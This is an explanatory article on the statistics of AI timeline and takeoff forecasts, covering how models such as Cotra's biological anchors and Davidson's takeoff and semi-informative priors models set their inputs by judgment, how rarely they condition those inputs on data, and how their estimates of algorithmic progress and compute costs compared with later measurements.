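# Why AI timeline and takeoff models rarely update their inputs on data

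## How a forecasting model can use data, and how it can do without

An AI timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of ability, called a milestone. Some models forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Others forecast something narrower, such as AI that can do all of a company's programming. Such forecasts predate the current AI industry. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the processing speed of the human brain in 1988 and predicted AGI for 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The 2025 model comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, and like most current models it descends from the 2020 "biological anchors" report.

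A takeoff model forecasts how fast progress runs once AI is powerful. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Its median forecast was about three years. Timeline and takeoff models overlap a good deal, because AI that helps with AI research brings later milestones forward, and several models produce both a date and a speed from one simulation. Many of them measure the distance to a milestone in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles even when training computation stays the same.

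Every AI timeline or takeoff model needs inputs, such as how much effective compute the milestone requires, how fast spending will grow, and how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so modelers give each one a range. They then choose separately what to do with that range when observations come in, a step for which the rest of statistics has a standard procedure.

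### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write θ for the values of all the inputs and D for the observed data. Bayes' rule is then

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability distribution a modeler gives the inputs before comparing the model with observations. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, or how probable the observed data would be if the inputs had the values θ. P(θ | D) is the posterior, the distribution over the inputs after weighting the prior by the likelihood. The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over the whole prior, and it only makes the posterior add up to one. Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues (2013) point out in *Approximate Bayesian Computation* that it cancels when one compares two values of an input. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods, which one can work out on paper.

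The likelihood is the hard part, because it requires a model that predicts something people can already observe and a statement of how large the measurement error might be. If a model's only output is the date of a future event, there is little to compare with the present except that the event has not happened. Modelers can compare more if the model also predicts how much AI speeds up research before full automation. One of the modelers at the AI Futures Project told a reader of its blog that they were eager for good real-world data on this speedup to compare with the model's predictions.

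### Forward Monte Carlo

Most timeline and takeoff models never reach the likelihood. They use forward Monte Carlo, which goes like this:

1. The modeler writes down a prior for each input, often with correlations between inputs.
2. A computer draws one value for each input at random from those priors.
3. It runs the model forward from the present with those values and records when the milestone arrives.
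4. It repeats the draw and the run some thousands of times.
5. The modeler sorts the recorded dates and reads off the median and the other percentiles.

Davidson's main results came from 10,000 simulation runs, none of which was compared with an observation at any step. For each input, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, then put half the probability between the first two and half between the last two. The web page that shows the output, *Monte Carlo analysis*, accurately describes the results as coming from "sampling the parameters according to Tom Davidson's beliefs". The median year for full automation of cognitive work was 2043. A tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030, and another tenth did not reach it before 2100.

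The spread in the model's output reflects the spread of beliefs about its inputs, carried through its equations. Running the model is still useful because people are bad at combining a dozen uncertain quantities in their heads. It can show that two opinions held by the same person are inconsistent, or that one input drives nearly all of the result. But more runs only reduce the noise from random sampling and don't correct a poorly chosen prior.

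### Three ways for data to enter

AI timeline and takeoff models do contain some data. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, some parameter values rest on empirical data and the rest are "intuitive guesses", and this description roughly fits the whole field. Data can enter a model in three ways, which differ in how much of the model they affect.

A plug-in estimate is a value for one model input that the modeler takes from a separate data analysis. Davidson fitted an economic growth model to the history of computer hardware, found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had gone with about five doublings of computation per dollar, and used that figure as an input to the takeoff model. Later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the doubling time of AI time horizons by hand, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, after new results from METR, an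 organisation that measures AI capabilities. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A plug-in estimate can be statistically excellent, but the model misses whatever the same data might imply about its other inputs.

To calibrate a model, the modeler picks a figure it ought to reproduce, such as today's growth rate, and adjusts a parameter until it does. Davidson does something close to this for software. By most measurements in particular domains, algorithms seemed to double in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson cautiously assumed 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for AGI, combined this with an admittedly shaky estimate of how fast research spending had grown, and got 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending. Calibration keeps a model from contradicting the present. However,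 when two parameters jointly determine the growth rate, many pairs of values reproduce it equally well, and the modeler has to choose among them on other grounds.

Conditioning compares whole simulations with observations, then reweights or discards each simulation according to how well it matches. The simplest version, which Sunnåker and colleagues describe, takes a draw from the prior, simulates data from it, and discards the draw if the simulated data differ from the real data by more than a tolerance the modeler sets. The remaining draws approximate the posterior. If the tolerance is wide enough to keep every draw, the procedure returns the prior and is equivalent to forward Monte Carlo.

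Other fields have long updated judged priors on data. *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding* (2007) starts much as a timeline model does, with experts supplying distributions for the inputs of an epidemic model and a computer running the model forward from each draw. The method then weights each draw by how well it fits the data and resamples the draws according to those weights, which gives updated distributions for the inputs and the projections together. Because each draw contains a value for every input, the weighting can shift even the inputs that nobody can measure.

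Calling a timeline model "not fitted to data" means that nobody conditioned it on data, even if some of its inputs rest on careful data work. Davidson's model is a borderline case. Some draws implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. Davidson had the computer redraw these until they no longer did, which cut the median distance between the 20% and 100% marks from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. This crudely conditioned the model on one rough fact about the present. It left out the training requirement for AGI, because the prior for that input already allowed for AI's present limits. A fuller case came only in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) filtered its simulations on a new measurement.

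### A worked example

A model with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Suppose that a milestone lies L orders of magnitude of effective compute away, each order being a factor of ten, and that effective compute grows by g orders a year. The wait in years is

T = L / g

Davidson's simplest calculation divides a gap by an average growth rate, so a gap of 4 orders of magnitude at about 0.5 a year takes 8 years to close. Now let the gap L be either 4 or 8 and the rate g either 0.5 or 1, with all four pairs equally likely. Forward Monte Carlo gives waits of 4, 8, 8 and 16 years in equal shares, with a mean of 9 years.

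Then someone measures growth at 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2. The measurement is off by 0.05, or 0.25 standard deviations, if the true rate g is 1, and by 0.45, or 2.25 standard deviations, if g is 0.5. The height of a normal curve z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the likelihood ratio is exp((2.25² − 0.25²)/2) = exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1 in favour of g = 1. Because the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are also about 12 to 1, and the probability of g = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.92.

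The odds on L stay even, because a measurement of speed gives no information about distance. The average wait is 6 years if g = 1 and 12 years if g = 0.5, so the new mean wait is 0.92 × 6 + 0.08 × 12, about 6.5 years.

A plug-in estimate would have done nearly as well up to this point. Setting g to 0.95 gives a wait of 4.2 or 8.4 years, with a mean of 6.3. When a measurement directly informs only one input, conditioning on it adds little except an allowance for error.

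Suppose five years pass and the milestone has not arrived. Only the pair L = 4, g = 1 implied arrival by then, so its probability drops to zero and the probabilities of the other three pairs rise proportionally so that they sum to one. This calculation ignores the new growth data those years would bring.

| L | g | Wait T (years) | Prior | After the growth measurement | After five years without arrival |
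|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Mean wait from the start | | | 9 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

The probability that L = 8 has risen from 0.5 to about 0.93, although nobody has measured L, the amount of effective compute at which the model assumes that the milestone is reached. The model uses growth data to update the rate, and the fact that the milestone has not yet arrived to update L. A plug-in estimate could not have updated L, because no separate data analysis had produced a value for it.

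Non-arrival is strong evidence about the threshold only because the growth measurement had already more or less settled the rate. Without that measurement, five years of non-arrival would have left each of the three surviving pairs with a probability of one third. L = 8 and g = 0.5 would then each have had a probability of two thirds, because a high threshold and slow growth explain a late arrival equally well. Non-arrival also makes the two inputs dependent, which they were not before. If g is 1, L must be 8, but if g is 0.5, both values of L are equally likely. A modeler who revises inputs one at a time will miss that link.

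### Why modelers might not condition

Real models have many more than two inputs, but the arithmetic is the same and computers do it easily. There are four possible reasons why modelers still rarely condition on data.

Models may rarely update their inputs on data because the data are too scarce to narrow them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, found that four differently shaped growth curves fit the record equally well and then diverge in their forecasts. A milestone that nobody has seen may also have no usable likelihood. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one does. Trends may also break, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges benchmark trends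 sometimes do, and a fit to older data would then describe a process that has since changed. Or the cause may be habit, in a community used to ranges set by judgment and to tools that only run forwards. One such tool is Squiggle, an estimation language for effective altruists, whose announcement, *squiggle early access*, lists the lack of "backward Bayesian inference" among its weaknesses.

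## 2020: biological anchors and the data it had

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and most current timeline and takeoff models descend from it. At the time, GPT-3 was the most advanced language model in the world, and nobody had trained anything close to transformative AI. This is therefore the case where we would most expect scarce data to keep a modeler from conditioning on it.

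Cotra first built a probability distribution over the computation that a transformative model would require with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications). She then forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much a developer would pay for it. The probability for a given year is the chance that the amount of computation a developer can afford exceeds the amount required.

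### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra took the starting points from biology because the human brain is the one working example of general intelligence. Three of the six hypotheses share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to process as much experience as a human takes in during one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that a neural network learns. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. H is about one second for predicting the next word and about 30 million seconds for a skill whose results only show after a year.

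For F, Cotra started from an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the human brain and multiplied it by ten, because she judged 2020 designs to be somewhat worse than nature's. The usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks gave a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴, and published scaling experiments suggested an α of about 0.8. No experiment gave a value for H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons and treated each as a separate hypothesis.

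Of the other three hypotheses, the lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds (32 years) it takes a person to reach peak productivity. Cotra raised the result, 10²⁴ FLOP, "somewhat arbitrarily" by three orders of magnitude. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, roughly 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

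| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than evolution | no estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each hypothesis describes the true minimum. She reached them partly by asking cumulative questions, such as how likely it was that the long-horizon hypothesis or something cheaper would work (about 80%), and she acknowledged that they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. If p_i(C) is the distribution over the requirement C under hypothesis i, and w_i its weight, the combined distribution is

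p(C) = Σ w_i × p_i(C)

Conditioning this mixture on an observation D would multiply each weight w_i by the likelihood P(D | i), rescale the weights and update each p_i. The difficulty is finding a D that is more probable under some of the six hypotheses than under others. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he objected mainly to the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

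### From a requirement to a date

Cotra used three trends to forecast how much training computation would be affordable. Algorithmic progress halves the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, then levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Cotra based that ceiling on the cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

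A rough forecast for 2040 starts from Cotra's 2020 figure of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 256 times as much in 2040, and $100 billion buys about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms improve at the same pace, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is well above the short-horizon median and a little below the genome median. The forecast for 2040 is the share of the mixture that lies below 7 × 10³² FLOP.

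With Cotra's settings, the model gave a probability of a transformative model of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability cannot exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that no transformative model would arrive this century if the requirement was larger than the evolution anchor. The median was 2052. Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, according to the guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

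Cotra's model used a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude for the compute requirement, but a single number for each of the three trends. Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, objected that the final forecast therefore left out uncertainty about the trends. Because the trends were fixed, the model did not run a full forward Monte Carlo simulation. Barnett expected slower hardware progress than Cotra did and thought a corrected forecast would be both wider and later. A reader replied that a wider distribution also makes early dates more likely, and the early side turned out to matter more.

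### What the inputs rested on

For each input, the table lists the data that existed in 2020, how Cotra chose the value, and whether she checked any of the input's implications against observations.

| Input | Data in 2020 | How Cotra chose the value | Comparison with an observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (F) | Synapse counts and firing rates | Brain estimate times ten, by judgment | Loose: AI models against bees and mice |
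| Parameters (P) | Ratios in existing networks | Typical ratio applied to F | None separate from F |
| Data needed (K, α) | Scaling experiments on smaller models | Extrapolation, with a wide range | None at the scale in question |
| Horizon length (H) | None for a transformative task | Three ranges covering one second to 32 years | Loose: models had not learned to learn new games |
| Weights on the hypotheses | None | Judgment | Partial: AI at low compute levels was not transformative |
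| Algorithmic progress | Six image models, 2012 to 2019, and a few older series | 16-month halving time, lengthened to 2 to 3.5 years | None |
| Price of computation | Decades of chip prices | A value between the old trend and the recent one | None |
| Spending | A few years of training costs, company finances, past megaprojects | $1 billion in 2025, then a path up to a ceiling | None |

For the final probabilities by year, the only available check was non-arrival, and Cotra did use it.

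### An update on what had not happened

Some of the hypotheses gave a real chance that a transformative model would need no more computation than developers had already used. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if that much were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already, or at least something with a massive economic effect. She called this an "efficient markets" argument and turned it into an adjustment meant to "loosely approximate a Bayesian update".

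The adjustment works like a likelihood function that Cotra chose by hand. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and left probabilities above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged. Between those points, the share of probability she kept rose evenly with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP kept about half. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others.

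Cotra then adjusted the weights for the lost probability, also by feel. Bayes' rule would have multiplied the lifetime anchor's weight by about 0.7, because 70% of its distribution survived. Cotra instead described an update of "almost a factor of ~2" against it and gave it a weight of 5%. A formal update on the same evidence would have moved the forecast and its median date only slightly, because the cuts to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors come to about 3.5% of the whole mixture at the final weights. Within about a year, other modelers had given non-arrival a formal likelihood.

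Cotra also argued against the genome anchor from what researchers had failed to build. She considered a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Training such a model would have cost a little over $2 million under the genome anchor and about $200 million under the ordinary neural network assumptions. Researchers had tried to build models that learn new skills this way and had not managed anything so impressive, which is surprising only if the lower figure is right. Cotra called this substantial evidence against the genome anchor and gave the anchor 10%, but she did not work out the likelihood ratio.

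Cotra's comparison of whole models with animals was weaker. The framework implied that the AI of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, which she judged not obviously inconsistent with what people saw. It is hard to think of a result in 2020 that would have clearly failed this test, since nobody has a common scale for language models and bees.

### Algorithmic progress up close

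Cotra had data on algorithmic progress, the input that did most to make her forecast date wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reprints the passage in which she explains her forecast of that progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who rebuilt six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and recorded the computation this took. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Over the seven years, the computation needed for the same performance halved about every 16 months.

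Cotra had two other sources. Commercial software for a standard set of optimization problems halved its running time about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, on fixed hardware. An older study of six domains suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to a colleague familiar with it. Cotra didn't examine that study in detail, partly because most of it predated the deep learning boom.

She then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She argued that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for the compute needed to train a transformative model that did not exist. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

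Alexander compared the assumptions with later data from Epoch AI, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's takeoff model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figure was 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but left out the lengthening of training runs, which added some growth. Algorithms improved about 3-fold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

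Cotra's adjustment accounts for about three tenths of the gap between 1.3 and 3 on a logarithmic scale, since the unadjusted halving time of 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement a year. The other seven tenths came from the image data. Alexander's explanation is that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the big savings. A careful statistical fit to the six models would not have fixed this, because it would have precisely estimated the rate of progress on the wrong task.

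By December 2022 Epoch AI had a better estimate, that the computation needed for a given capability halved about every nine months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now estimates that it falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, so even the corrected figure of 3 may be too low.

Alexander puts the distance from 2020's models to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives about 13 years, so that estimate accounts for nearly all of the difference. Cotra's median was more than 22 years after 2020 because the trends in her model slow down in later decades.

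Davidson's model has had a proper rerun, in which its median fell from 2043 to 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current expectations. Those expectations are also forecasts, so the match can't confirm the model's estimate of how much effective compute AGI needs. The rerun does show that the wrong growth rate was enough to explain the late date.

Correcting this did not require a joint fit. People can measure growth in effective compute directly, and replacing the old plug-in estimate with a newer one would have removed most of the error. Using a distribution would also have warned readers how uncertain the estimate was. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who argued two years after the report that it was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single values. Cotra published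 alternative forecasts and a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs, but the report still gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median that Alexander considers current.

### A rerun with tournament forecasts

Another way to test inputs set by judgment is to ask other people for their estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about global catastrophes and technology. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the institute reran Cotra's model with the answers that corresponded to its inputs. Each of the relevant questions had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters.

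| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending after that | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
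| Computation required in 2020 | Mixture of six anchors | No forecast |

With the superforecasters' median forecasts as inputs, the probability that a developer could afford a transformative model by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar also tried the ends of the forecasters' ranges. The most aggressive inputs gave 32% by 2050 and a median around 2065, while the most conservative gave 7% and a median after 2100. Growth in spending made the largest difference, followed by the price of computation.

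Forty years is a large shift for inputs that leave out the requirement. But the comparison has flaws. The tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. It also asked only about image classification algorithms, and only up to 2030. The forecasters also made mistakes that more data would have prevented. According to a team summary that Hadshar quotes, five of eight members based their hardware forecasts on faulty data, and some predicted future prices higher than manufacturers had already reached.

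Epoch AI estimated that by 2023 a developer had already spent more on a single training run than had been forecast for 2024. Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, and the superforecasters missed by more. They forecast faster progress than Cotra only in algorithms, where she had made her worst error. In the rerun, their low figures for spending and hardware outweighed their forecast of faster algorithmic progress.

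The superforecasters did not accept the model's output either. The rerun gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Part of the gap may come from the definition, since the institute asked about a year in which world output rose by more than 15% above its previous peak. The rest presumably reflects doubts about the model's structure or about the requirement, which nobody had asked them to estimate.

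### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). She gave three main reasons for the change: a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a higher chance that training on short horizons would be enough, and faster progress than she had expected. Possible regulation and the need for massive investment pushed her estimate later.

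Only the last two causes are responses to evidence, since lowering the bar redefines the event. The greater weight on short horizons is closest to an update by the mixture formula. Language models trained to predict the next word had turned out more useful than the longer-horizon hypotheses would suggest, so Cotra moved weight towards shorter horizons. But she chose the new weights by judgment, as she had the original ones, and revising by hand always leaves some room to suspect that a modeler is steering towards an answer that feels right.

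She also corrected the price of computation. In 2020 she had used a chip that was about to be replaced by one with two to three times the performance per dollar, and rental prices two to three times higher than large companies paid. She had also assumed that training runs used a third of a chip's capacity, which had since risen to about half. Together, the three corrections lower the price by a factor of between 6 and 13. If the price halves every 2.5 years, that equals six to nine years of hardware progress. A specialist could have supplied most of these facts in 2020.

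### How scarce the data were

The price of computation had the longest record of any input. It had halved every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. To fit a trend to this record, Cotra would have had to decide how much weight to give the older period. She assumed a halving time of 2.5 years, a compromise between the two periods. Barnett, who relied more on the recent decade, gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. Cotra's compromise has held up reasonably well over the first few years, so following the recent data more closely would not obviously have done better.

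The spending record was short and unstable. A 2018 analysis by OpenAI had found that the cost of the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, but later work with more data put the doubling time at around six months. According to Epoch AI, the faster trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published it. The data on algorithms came from the six image models, which were enough to fit a trend but came from the wrong task.

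There was no data series for the horizon length or the compute requirement, because nobody had ever trained a transformative model. These inputs have the widest ranges in the report, and scarce data does explain why they were not updated. The only direct evidence was that training runs of up to about 10²³ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, and most of the probability lay many orders of magnitude above that.

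A lack of data explains less about Cotra's inputs for the three trends. Having only six data points, or two conflicting trends, is a reason to use a wide distribution, but she used single values. She also hadn't used all the data that existed. She wrote that semiconductor specialists regularly publish detailed price forecasts, that she had read none of them and interviewed no hardware experts, and that these estimates were the most likely in the report to be "knowably mistaken". In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she explained that she had put most of her effort into the structure of the framework and that many inputs were not yet settled.

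Cotra's focus on the compute requirement was defensible, because a quantity with a range of 20 orders of magnitude looks like a better target for research than a growth rate with a range of two or three. But a small error in a growth rate compounds every year, while errors in the anchors can cancel. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changed the model's estimates, because the anchors with the lowest and highest compute requirements had offset each other.

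### Whether the anchors bear on the date at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the anchors altogether. He argued that evolution and the brain use computation differently from AI, so the amounts they use don't show how much researchers will need. Earlier attempts to predict AI's arrival from biology, such as Moravec's in 1988, had failed. Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews the dispute and compares the supposed mistake to forecasting space travel from the size of rockets without asking whether anyone knows how to build one.

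In statistical terms, Yudkowsky objects that the prior on the requirement contains almost no information. If he is right, its centre depends arbitrarily on which biological quantities Cotra picked, and only evidence about AI itself could improve the prior.

The reply is that computation and understanding can partly substitute for each other. Someone with no idea how intelligence works could in principle rerun evolution using an enormous amount of computation, and each improvement in understanding reduces the amount needed. Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress as an input, which lowers the requirement every year. On this view, the anchors give a rough upper limit, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI and a cleverer method would get there sooner.

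Yudkowsky doubted that any smooth rate could capture the growth of understanding, and Alexander's post quotes a challenge to such rates. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed every few years, a decade of progress cuts it by a factor of 8 to 16. The techniques of 2006 should therefore have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players a decade later. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to work out how to train deep networks.

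The challenge is strong against Cotra's rate, which was far too slow. It is weaker against the framework, which can accommodate a faster rate, though perhaps not a jump from impossible to feasible. According to Alexander, AI since 2020 has advanced mainly through more computation and measurable efficiency gains, and no shift has been large enough to make effective compute useless as a measure. Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. He was right to expect an earlier date, but because deep learning moved faster than Cotra assumed, not because a new paradigm appeared.

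## 2020 to 2021: two models that did use a likelihood

Cotra adjusted her biological anchors by hand for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. Doing this formally requires a likelihood. Two other models from Open Philanthropy used one, so they can test the objection that a milestone nobody has seen cannot supply a likelihood because there are no past cases to compare the model with. One counts every year without AGI as an observation. The other fits an equation to twelve thousand years of economic growth and uses it to predict the date of an unprecedented explosion in output.

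### Sixty-four failed trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns how much effort and computation went into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked what probability the person should give to AGI by 2036, counting a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work.

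In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. The prior for p is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

P(p) ∝ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the mean of this distribution is a/(a + b). If the chance of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is

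P(n failures | p) = (1 − p)^n

This is a likelihood, and it requires no example of a success. Multiplying it by the prior gives

P(p | n failures) ∝ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

The result is another beta distribution, with b + n in place of b. The expected chance of success in the next trial is therefore

a / (a + b + n)

The parameters a and b are, in effect, the numbers of successes and failures imagined before the first real trial. Setting both to 1 gives the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule works badly for AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that it would have required the people at Dartmouth to expect a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

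Davidson kept a = 1 and chose a much lower first-trial probability, a/(a + b), drawing on four comparisons. Ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build suggested 1/300 conservatively and 1/50 optimistically. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested at most 1/130. The number of transformative technologies that researchers were already trying to build in 2020 suggested less than 1/100, since otherwise too many of them would arrive at once. Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

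For the central estimate, a is 1 and b is 299. After 64 failures, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(1 + 299 + 64), or 1/364. The probability that all sixteen trials up to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

That leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036.

### Other ways to count trials

When each calendar year is one trial, every year counts equally however many people are working on AI. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year, which would produce about four trials a year, and Davidson set the new first-trial probability so that this growth rate would leave the forecast unchanged. But the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. That rate produces ten or eleven trials a year and raises the central forecast for 2036 to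 8%.

Under the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. To convert research into compute, Davidson assumed that one doubling of total research effort was equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The largest run in 2036 would cost $100 million in one scenario and $100 billion in another. Compute prices were falling and spending was rising, so many trials would occur between 2020 and 2036, and the central forecast is 15%. The forecast is higher partly because it gives weight to versions in which the trials began only recently, once enough computing power was available.

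| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For an overall forecast, Davidson initially gave each definition a weight of 30% and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then updated these weights on the failures to date. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious settings gave 1% by 2036, and more aggressive settings gave 18%.

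### How much the failures can settle

The next table uses calendar years and a = 1. The first and last columns are Davidson's, and the middle two follow from the formula.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021 after 64 failures | Share of the original chance left | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 44% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 94% | 1.5% |
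| 1/3000 | 1/3064 | 98% | 0.52% |

Two people whose first-trial probabilities differ by a factor of 60 still differ by a factor of more than 20 in their forecasts for 2036, after seeing all the evidence the model can use. A pessimist who expected AGI to take a thousand years hardly updates after 64 years without it.

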